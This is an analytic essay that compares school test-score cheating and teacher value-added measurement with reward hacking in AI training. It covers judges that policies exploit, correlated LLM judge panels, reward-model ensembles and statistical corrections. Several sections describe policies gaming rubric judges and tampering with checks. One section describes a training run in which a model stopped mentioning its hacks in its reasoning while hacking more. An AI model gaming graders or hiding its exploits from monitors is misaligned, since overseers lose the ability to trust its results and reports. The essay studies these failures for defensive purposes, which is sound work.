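In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for cheating in Chicago's elementary schools by using the fact that inflated scores are temporary. They searched for classes that had both a large rise in scores followed by a poor result the next year and a strange pattern of answers. For example, many students' sheets might share an identical run of answers, or students might miss easy questions but get hard ones right. Either feature can occur innocently, but the two rarely occur together in an honest class.

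Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago classrooms each year. Jacob's study of the city's accountability policy found that cheating rose substantially after high-stakes testing began, but could explain only a tiny part of the test-score gains.

Chicago later retested some classes under controlled conditions. Classes with both warning signs lost much of their apparent gain, while classes with large gains and ordinary answers mostly kept theirs. This kind of retest can reveal altered answers but not coaching, because well-coached children will do well again. A different test is sensitive to both, but it can't show which one raised the scores.

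The Atlanta case was much larger. Georgia checked answer sheets from its 2009 tests for classes where the number of answers changed from wrong to right was more than three standard deviations above the state average. If these counts followed a bell curve, about one honest class in 740 would exceed that threshold by chance. In 2011, state investigators reported cheating in 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined. They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and more than 80 confessed. In 2015, a jury convicted 11 former school district employees of racketeering.

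Atlanta's targets were based on the share of students who met set standards, not on value-added scores. But the targets rose each year, so a school that had cheated to reach one target had to improve on a false score to reach the next.

Erasure counts detect a particular method of cheating. A teacher who whispered answers during the test would leave no trace of this kind.

### The same responses in AI systems

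A trained policy can raise its score in ways that resemble all four of a teacher's responses:

| Response | In a classroom | In a trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Students know more of the subject | Responses get better by any reasonable standard |
| Reallocation | Tested skills gain time from untested ones | Responses improve on what the reward covers and get worse on what it omits |
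| Coaching | Students practise the test's quirks | Responses acquire features that a particular judge wrongly credits |
| Cheating | Somebody alters the answers | The policy tampers with the check or gets hold of the expected answers |

"Reward hacking" usually refers to everything below the first row, so it is a much broader term than "cheating". The boundaries are also less clear than in a school. An answer that contains a word the verifier mistakenly rewards is closest to coaching, but a policy that writes the word instead of solving the problem is close to cheating.

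Developers who compete for places on a leaderboard are in the same position as the teacher. A model that has met the benchmark's questions during training resembles a class that has seen the exam paper, even if nobody intended it. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, looked for signs of this by having copies of a model delete parts of 100 questions, reword them and add irrelevant text before another copy answered. Several models did better with the damaged questions than with faithful versions. They suspect that the combined fragments helped the models recall the test. But several rewritings might also have given a model more ways to understand the question, so the result is a reason to investigate, not proof of prior exposure.

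### Training against a rubric

The fullest evidence on coaching and reallocation in trained models comes from two experiments in 2026. In both, a judge checked each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the judge marked as met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the reference reward, which was not used to train the policy.

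Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The stronger judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

Mahmoud and colleagues then measured what the policy was learning. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

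Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The proxy reward kept climbing under the weak judge, while the reference reward rose much less and then levelled off. The two rewards stayed close with the stronger judge. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher reference rewards on the medical prompts, but their exploitation rates under the weak judge rose by about the same amount.

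The levels in the table probably overstate deliberate-looking exploitation, for the same reason that the optimizer's curse occurs. A verdict that has just changed from "no" to "yes" is more likely to be a mistake than a verdict picked at random, even if the policy isn't exploiting anything. The rate could also rise just because real improvements were running out and most of the remaining changes were due to chance. But chance changes go in both directions, so they can't explain why the weak judge's average reward kept rising after the panel's stalled.

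HealthBench, an outside benchmark with criteria written by physicians, also supports the finding. The score of the policy trained with the weak medical judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept essentially all of its gain.

### Which criteria the judges wrongly credited

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge inferred something the response didn't say, or overlooked a missing reason or qualification. In the other 29.4%, the response was on the right topic, or mentioned a related idea, but didn't make the required point.

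A hurried human marker might make the same mistakes. The weak judge made about seven times as many as the stronger one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policies had learned to write the kind of incomplete answer that judges already tended to pass, rather than discovering some unusual trigger.

The other experiment, in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found a decline in the reference reward as well as a gap. The paper's proposed remedy is to leave random criteria out of the reward at each step. The experiment again used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for training, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per word, as the reference judge. Every 20 steps, both judges scored Qwen3-8B's responses to questions from benchmarks that were not part of its training.

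On medical questions, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The size of the gap at any one moment means little, since GPT-4o-mini may just score leniently. But as Yang and colleagues point out, constant leniency can't make one score fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that the reference judge's errors might have changed as the policy's style changed. This is a real possibility, because Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers' error rates depend on the source of the work they check.

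### A better score for a worse answer

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly can still reward the wrong thing if the rubric leaves something out. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model's responses with those of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge.

The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

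This resembles the reallocation in Chicago. Criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact or a warning, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims.

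The judges' preference for the original model depends partly on their instructions. When they judged without the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues told them to count false claims and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but judges with different instructions might have valued completeness more. Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim that the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline, since they didn't train a policy on a rebalanced rubric.

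Using the stronger training judge more than halved the loss of overall quality in both subjects, but it couldn't eliminate the loss because a better judge doesn't add missing scoring criteria.

### When the reference shares the flaw

A reference judge serves much the same purpose as a low-stakes second test. Because it scores the same responses again, it avoids the problem that students may not try as hard on the second test. But as with the two tests, any mistake that the training judge and the reference judge share cancels out of the gap between their scores.

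Mahmoud and colleagues chose panel members from three different companies to reduce this risk. They also compared the panel with medical and science experts on roughly 3,000 verdicts in each subject. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 for agreement with the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100 that weights passes and failures equally. The weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

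The stronger training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, no worse than the panel. So when the two disagree, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right, and some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been deserved. The evidence against the weak judge is firmer, because experts also found it less accurate and the policy trained with it got worse on HealthBench, although a language model did the marking on that benchmark.

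A weak and a strong judge made the same kinds of mistake, so other language models may make them too. If all language models tend to accept an answer just because it is on topic, adding more of them to the panel won't reveal the problem. People would have to mark some of the responses, and they would need enough time to avoid the same shortcut.

### Penalising the evidence

Developers can also look for gaming in a model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes open discussion of how to exploit the grading. This is a little like checking a school's internal emails for signs of gaming, and either method works only as long as such discussions keep appearing in writing.

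*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

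Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and their number grew in line with those features. The model would have mentioned 89 of the 100 hacks at the start and 80 of 126 at the end. The number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from a single pair of runs. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

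Campbell's law also applies here. Once the reward depended on how the model worded its reasoning, training optimized that wording too, which made it a less useful sign of what the model was doing.

### Intent

A teacher who alters an answer sheet knows she is doing wrong, and courts and employers treat it as deliberate misconduct. A policy can learn to exploit a judge without deciding to. If responses with some feature earn more reward than the average for their group, the algorithm makes that feature more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread in this way.

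The silence in Google's run could have the same explanation. By chance, some responses may have taken a shortcut without discussing it, avoided the penalty, and so become more common. This would look like concealment even if the policy had no aim of concealing anything.

At the start of that run, though, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks, so at least some of them seem to have followed from something like a plan. This matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, because a general practice of looking for weaknesses in the grading could carry over to new tasks, while a habit that pleases one judge may be useless with another.

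### Speed of search

In Koretz's district, teachers took four years to bring results on the new test back to the old level. In Chicago, the estimated effect of the policy was still growing after four years.

Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training runs involved grading about a million responses in a day and a half. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its peak HealthBench score after roughly 15 hours. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted four known biases in a judge, one at a time, on each of two datasets. Exploitation became visible in six of the eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. Checking for score inflation once a year may be often enough for a school district, but a developer who waits until the end of a training run to check could miss the whole process.

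### Professional norms

Thousands of Chicago teachers had reason and opportunity to cheat, yet Jacob and Levitt's estimate implies that most didn't, at least not seriously enough to detect. Fear of dismissal is part of the reason, and the belief that cheating is wrong presumably is too. Norms restrain coaching and reallocation much less, because many people see preparing children for an important exam as part of a teacher's job. Norms against cheating can also break down across a whole organisation, as they did in Atlanta, where principals took part in the cheating.

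A policy has no career or colleagues to restrain it, but it starts training with habits from earlier stages, and the drift penalty keeps it close to them. Those habits can also prevent gaming. Egashira and colleagues' instruction-trained model, for example, never produced the word that would have been wrongly rewarded. Developers may be getting better at instilling such restraint. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

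### Going back to an earlier version

If somebody notices that a policy has got worse, a developer who saved earlier copies can restore one from before that happened, but a district can't give a year of science lessons back to children who spent it practising fractions.

The training reward doesn't help with this, since under the weak judge it was highest at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues used a measure that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers after seeing the rubric, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak.

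But going back doesn't repair the judge, so a new run against it will probably exploit the same weaknesses, as the runs with larger policies did. A developer can instead penalise the exploits that monitoring has found and train again, but the policy may then learn exploits that the monitoring misses.

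## Averaging, shrinkage and ensembles

A district that cannot replace its test, or a developer who cannot replace a judge, can still reduce some errors by combining or adjusting scores. These methods work best against random error and do little about an error that all the scores share.

### More years of data

In the running example, averaging a teacher's scores over three years raises their reliability from 0.53 to 0.77, and averaging over five years raises it to 0.85. However, Goldhaber and Hansen (2013), in *Is it Just a Bad Class?*, found that using more than three years of scores improved prediction little in practice, partly because teachers change.

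A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher's true effect in one year correlates at 0.9 with her true effect one year later, at 0.81 two years later, and so on. The table gives the correlation between her average past score and her true effect next year.

| Years averaged | If her teaching never changes | If it changes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
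| 3 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

By the fifth year, the old scores do slightly more harm than good. Giving recent years more weight would prevent the decline, but the gain over three years would still be small.

### Pulling scores towards the average

Shrinkage needs no new data. The usual version is called "empirical Bayes", because analysts estimate the spread of true effects from the scores themselves. Koedel and colleagues give the formula, here in the notation of the earlier sections:

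$$\hat\theta_j^{\,\text{EB}}=a_j\,\hat\theta_j+(1-a_j)\,\bar\theta,\qquad a_j=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\hat\theta_j$ is the teacher's raw score, $\bar\theta$ is the average for all teachers, and $\sigma_j^2$ is the error variance of this teacher's score. The weight $a_j$ is the score's reliability. If the average is zero, a raw score of +0.30 becomes +0.16 at a reliability of 0.53 and +0.23 at 0.77.

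In the example, shrinkage reduces the typical error in a one-year score (the square root of the average squared error) from 0.14 to 0.10 across all teachers, but the error is larger for unusual teachers. A teacher whose true effect is +0.30 will get a shrunken score of about +0.16 on average, and her typical error rises from 0.14 to 0.16. Shrinkage makes the estimate less accurate for anyone more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the average, or roughly one teacher in eleven.

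Shrinkage is most likely to hide an unusual teacher when the class is small. One-year reliability is 0.39 for a class of 10 and 0.55 for a class of 30. Suppose two teachers both have a true effect of +0.30, and the district pays a bonus for a shrunken score above +0.20. The teacher with 30 students has a 32% chance of the bonus, and the teacher with 10 students has a 13% chance. North Carolina's small schools crowded both ends of the ranking because their raw scores were noisy. Shrinkage instead tends to keep small classes away from both ends, so it also makes a weak teacher with few students harder to identify.

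How noisy a teacher's score is can depend on which students they teach, as well as on class size. Stacy, Guarino and colleagues, in *Does the Precision and Stability of Value-Added Estimates of Teacher Performance Depend...*, found that the year-to-year stability of one-year scores can depend on students' earlier achievement, race and socio-economic status, and that the differences were large. A district that shrinks each score according to that score's precision may therefore pull some teachers' scores more strongly towards the average because of which groups of students they teach.

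Koedel and colleagues cite two studies that found little benefit from shrinkage. One of them, *An Evaluation of Empirical Bayes's Estimation of Value-Added Teacher Performance Measures* (Guarino, Maxfield and colleagues, 2015), used simulated and real data to test how well shrunken estimates rank teachers. This finding is compatible with the fall in typical error from 0.14 to 0.10, because shrinkage can make scores more accurate without changing how teachers rank. For example, if every teacher has 25 students and one year of data, shrinkage multiplies every score's distance from the average by 0.53, so the ranking stays exactly the same.

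### Using shrunken scores in research

Economists also use value-added scores to study other outcomes, such as whether the students of high-scoring teachers earn more as adults. Noise in the scores makes this relationship look weaker than it is. At a reliability of 0.53, regressing earnings on raw scores gives about 53% of the true slope. Shrinking every score by the same factor reduces the spread of the scores and restores the slope, and many researchers have assumed that shrinkage corrects the problem in general.

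*Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression* (Chen, Gu and Kwon, 2026) shows that this assumption is safe when all the scores are equally noisy. When they are not, it requires, roughly, that the amount of noise in a teacher's score be unrelated to the outcome once the teacher's true effect is known.

Suppose half the teachers have classes of 10 and half have classes of 30, and one unit of teacher quality raises the outcome by 2 in small classes and by 1 in large ones. The average slope is 1.5, but a regression on shrunken scores gives about 1.4, because it puts more weight on the large classes, where the scores are more reliable. Chen and colleagues recommend an older correction instead, which subtracts the average error variance directly:

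$$\hat\beta=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)-\operatorname{mean}(\sigma_j^2)}$$

*Y* is the outcome and *X* is the raw score. In the example, with enough teachers, this gives 1.5. The bias from shrinkage is modest here, but Chen and colleagues found it could be severe in simulations based on real data. They also reanalysed two studies, one of patent examiners and one of teachers in a low-income country, and the choice of method made a potentially important difference in one of them. Stacy and colleagues' findings suggest that the requirement will often not be met for teachers, since the student characteristics that affect the noise may well affect later earnings too.

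In its simple form, the older correction requires the score and the outcome to come from different students, because a bad year for one class could lower both.

Even when a regression slope is correct, its standard error can be too small. Deeb (2021), in *A Framework for Using Value-Added in Regressions*, points out that the usual standard errors don't account for the value-added scores being estimates. In Deeb's simulation, 95% confidence intervals based on the usual standard errors contained the true value 72.4% of the time. With data on North Carolina third-graders, the corrected standard errors were 37% to 70% larger than the usual ones.

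### How many independent judges a panel contains

The AI counterpart of adding years is adding judges. Suppose *k* judges each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *c*. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\Big[k\sigma^2+k(k-1)c\,\sigma^2\Big]=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}$$

The first term in the bracket comes from the judges' separate errors and the second from the pairs. If the judges were independent, the average of $k_{\text{eff}}$ of them would have a variance of $\sigma^2/k_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

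$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

A panel of nine judges has an effective size of nine if their errors are uncorrelated and one if their errors are identical. If the errors of any two judges have correlation $c > 0$, the effective size approaches $1/c$ as the panel grows and never exceeds it.

The same formula applies to students who share a classroom. In the running example, the classroom shock gives the errors of two students in the same class a correlation of about 0.04, far lower than the correlation between AI judges' errors. A class of 25 therefore contains as much information as 13 independent students.

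Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When choosing the better of two responses, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.0 independent judges, which implies a correlation near 0.44.

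The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. Methods that give more weight to more accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the 94% expected from independent judges, even when Kohli gave those methods the correct answers.

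Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and nine models that side with a large minority of people would all count as wrong. The comparison with the best judge is also slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli chose the best judge using the same items. But with 1,000 items, that advantage is too small to explain the result on a second set of sentences, where the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%.

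A panel of judges can be useful even when it is equivalent to only a few independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping. It estimated that these were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a model family helped more than adding a prompt.

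More accurate judges may share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses:

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
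| The six frontier and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Frontier models from different companies made correlated errors when used as judges. Their average error correlation was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. But a frontier model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding the small models to the frontier panel doubled its effective size.

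The table also shows why developers shouldn't choose a panel just because it has the highest effective number of judges. The formula describes how much averaging improves on one typical member, so five poor judges who err separately can still be much worse than three good ones who err together. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier models were less accurate and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3%.

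The average correlation among judges can also fail to reflect errors concentrated in part of a panel. Hossain and colleagues found that if a few judges share a weakness, this average can fall even as majority decisions get worse.

Correlated judges also make it easy to overstate the evidence that one system is better than another. Ten judges comparing 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 votes, but these are not 1,000 independent observations. In one part of the benchmark, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples of 100 pairs when they treated the votes as independent, and in 52% when they counted each pair once. On mathematics, the two methods almost always agreed.

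### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can average reward models in the same way. Suppose five models each have a reliability of 0.53, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Averaging them reduces error as much as averaging 1.9 independent models would, and gives a reliability of 0.68. In the earlier best-of-16 example, this would raise the winner's true quality from 1.29 to 1.46 standard deviations above the mean. An unlimited number of such models would raise it only to 1.52, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer.

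Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models differing only in their random seeds often disagreed, and they tested ensembles of five. In some ensembles the members had different seeds from pretraining onwards, while in others they shared a pretrained model and differed only in the seed for reward training. The researchers used each ensemble to choose the best of several summaries, then compared the chosen summary with one from the starting model. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary 90% of the time when the ensemble's members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when only their reward-training seeds differed, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used instead of an ensemble.

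The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it might have shared some of the ensembles' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a separate language model as judge, and single reward models again did significantly worse than ensembles. When they trained policies instead of selecting responses, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds.

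But some exploits worked on every member of the ensemble. In the assistant preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were in list format. Training against an ensemble raised the share in the policy's responses to roughly 50%. Another policy's summaries doubled in length. A policy that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer claims to get wrong.

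Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a theorem in 2026 that accounts for both the improvement and its limit. Let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be reward models from independent runs of the same training process, $R_n$ their average, and $\bar r$ the average over all the runs that the process could produce. Let $\pi(r)$ be the best policy for reward *r* under a fixed drift penalty, and let $r^*$ be true quality. If all the rewards are bounded, then

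$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(R_n)}[r^*]\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\bar r)}[r^*]$$

as *n* grows, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. If the process is right on average, so that $\bar r=r^*$, a large enough ensemble is as good as a perfect reward model. If the process tends to produce models that overrate lists, the ensemble converges on the policy that is best for a scorer that overrates lists. Adding models then has the same limitation as adding years for a teacher who always gets motivated children.

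The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a small ensemble will be close to its limit. The constant in the bound can grow exponentially as developers loosen the drift penalty, so ten models might be enough in one case and far too few in another.

### Penalties for disagreement and distance

Disagreement among an ensemble's members can also show where a score is uncertain. Eisenstein and colleagues tried subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean, which lowers the score of a response on which the members disagree. The members' scores may not be directly comparable, though, because the Bradley-Terry formula allows each reward model to add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt. If one member's scores are all 10 points lower than the others', an ensemble that takes the minimum score will always use that member's. The researchers dealt with this by training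 every model to keep the sum of the two scores in each preference pair close to zero.

In their tests, the simple mean was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine scores. Subtracting the standard deviation, or taking the minimum, helped slightly with summaries when the reward models were small. Neither method could detect the preference for lists, because the ensemble members agreed about it.

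Like shrinkage, a disagreement penalty distrusts high scores that are uncertain, but the two treat low scores differently. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and four responses have these scores:

| Response | Score | Standard deviation of error | Shrunken score | Score minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.1 |
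| C | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.64 | −1.3 |
| D | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.50 | −2.0 |

Both methods put B above A, because A's higher score is less certain. Shrinkage also raises D above C, since a poor score that is mostly noise is weak evidence of poor quality. The penalty instead pushes D further down. This difference rarely matters in best-of-*n*, which uses only the top-ranked response.

Shrinkage and the penalty can change a best-of-*n* choice only if uncertainty differs between the candidates. If all four errors had the same standard deviation, shrinkage would multiply every score by the same number and the penalty would subtract the same number from each, leaving the ranking unchanged.

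If the assumed spreads of quality and error are right, a response's shrunken score is its expected quality, so choosing the response with the highest score gives the best result on average. A penalty for disagreement among reward models lowers that average somewhat but protects against errors that are larger than the developer thinks.

Equal shrinkage has the same effect as a stronger penalty in training with a drift penalty. Under a penalty of strength $\tau$, shrinking every reward for a prompt towards their average by a factor *a* changes the best policy's multiplier for each response from $e^{r/\tau}$ to $e^{ar/\tau}$, apart from a constant that cancels. The developer would get the same policy by leaving the rewards alone and raising the penalty to $\tau/a$. At a reliability of 0.53, this makes the penalty 1.9 times as strong. In GRPO, however, dividing by the standard deviation of the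 group's rewards cancels the shrinkage.

A penalty for distance from the starting policy therefore limits the harm from all errors in the reward without correcting any of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the effect of an error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, so a strong penalty can prevent a lot of harm. But a strong penalty also limits how much the policy can learn from correct rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that developers want the policy to move far wherever the reward is trustworthy, and the penalty doesn't account for where that is. They found that ensembles and distance penalties work well together. At a given distance from the starting policy, training against an ensemble usually produced better responses than training against a single reward model.

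### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs can adjust the rewards directly. With the false positive rate $\rho_{FP}$ and Youden's index *J*, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\rho_{FP}}{J}$$

For the earlier verifier, which accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.29 instead of 1 for an accepted response and −0.14 instead of 0 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. The correction doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, just as Chen and colleagues' preferred regression corrects a slope without correcting any teacher's score.

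This correction is the reverse of shrinkage because it stretches the rewards. It also stretches the noise, multiplying its variance by $1/J^2$. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the stretching, so developers have to apply the correction after that step.

Gupta and Joshi also describe a variant that needs only the false negative rate. Developers can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. When researchers made a checker reject correct answers in certain formats, the trained model scored 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers' errors, the correction gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based checker. A related correction for reward models, which estimates error rates from a labelled sample, gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

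These methods assume that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected and every wrong answer equally likely to be accepted. When the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, the variant failed even with the true error rates.

Human feedback rarely has one uniform error rate either. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, give the example of a user who asks to move a meeting to 10 AM. Almost everyone will mark down a response that moves it to 2 PM. If someone wants support with a personal problem, however, people may disagree about whether practical help is better than sympathy. CleanRM therefore estimates separate error rates for each response *x* and uses them to correct the reward model's training loss. When the recorded label is "good", the corrected loss is

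$$\tilde\ell(\text{good})=\frac{\big(1-\rho_{FP}(x)\big)\,\ell(\text{good})-\rho_{FN}(x)\,\ell(\text{bad})}{1-\rho_{FP}(x)-\rho_{FN}(x)}$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss for each label. Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the loss on error-free labels on average, provided that the estimated rates are right. Noisy labels alone generally can't reveal those rates, because a response that people like half the time might be mediocre or might have careless annotators. The method therefore also needs a small set of trusted labels. It outperformed other noise corrections in their experiments, but it treats disagreement about sympathy and practical help as error around a single true preference, which may be the wrong description.

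The proof also requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 for every response. An exploitable error can break this condition. The verifier with the planted "python" error accepted every response containing that word, so for those responses the false positive rate was 1 and *J* was 0. Its verdicts on them gave no information about whether the answers were right, and the correction would have to divide by zero.

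## Multiple measures, audits and the right to appeal

Statistical corrections can only adjust existing scores. If a test leaves out science, or a rubric hardly mentions accuracy, the district or developer has to collect another measure, and someone has to check whether the new score is better.

### Three measures of a teacher

The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) compares four ways of combining a teacher's value-added score with classroom observations and a student survey. The Gates Foundation funded the project, and about 3,000 teachers volunteered for it. Researchers judged each combination by its reliability from year to year and by its correlation with teachers' effects on the state test and on a harder test with open-ended questions.

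| Weights | Middle-school English: reliability | State test | Harder test | Elementary maths: reliability | State test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for predicting the state test (81% or 85% value-added) | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Half value-added | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Equal thirds | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Half observations | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

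The MET project concluded that the best compromise was to give value-added between a third and a half of the weight. Its main illustration was middle-school English, where equal weights raised reliability by 0.25, but the gain was only 0.02 to 0.08 in the other three combinations of subject and school level. In elementary mathematics, equal weights also made the composite worse at predicting the harder test.

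Reliability can rise while prediction gets worse because the added measures may be repeatable measures of something else. Suppose a district averages a value-added score and an observation score, each scaled to have a variance of 1, with reliabilities $R_V$ and $R_O$. If their errors are unrelated and their true parts have covariance *c*, then

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{R_V+R_O+2c}{2+2c},\qquad \text{correlation with true value-added}=\frac{R_V+c}{\sqrt{R_V(2+2c)}}$$

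If value-added has the earlier reliability of 0.53, observations have a reliability of 0.67, and their true parts have a correlation of 0.3, then *c* is about 0.18. Averaging the two measures raises the reliability from 0.53 to 0.66 but lowers the correlation with the teacher's true effect on test scores from 0.73 to 0.63.

The best weights therefore depend on what the district wants to predict. *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching* (Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013), the technical paper behind the comparison, found that the best predictor of a measure tends to put most of its weight on that same measure. *Review of Two Culminating Reports from the MET Project* (Rothstein and Mathis, 2013) reports that ratings designed to predict value-added correlate at only about 0.4 with ratings designed to predict observation scores. Rothstein and Mathis argue that choosing weights means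 judging which parts of teaching matter most, a judgment the project's data hardly help with. This seems right, since reliability alone can't justify a measure when adding teachers' height would also make the composite more reliable.

The MET project also warned that weighting test gains heavily could lead teachers to neglect everything else. This is plausible, given how schools have responded to high-stakes tests, but the project couldn't check it because it attached no consequences to its measures.

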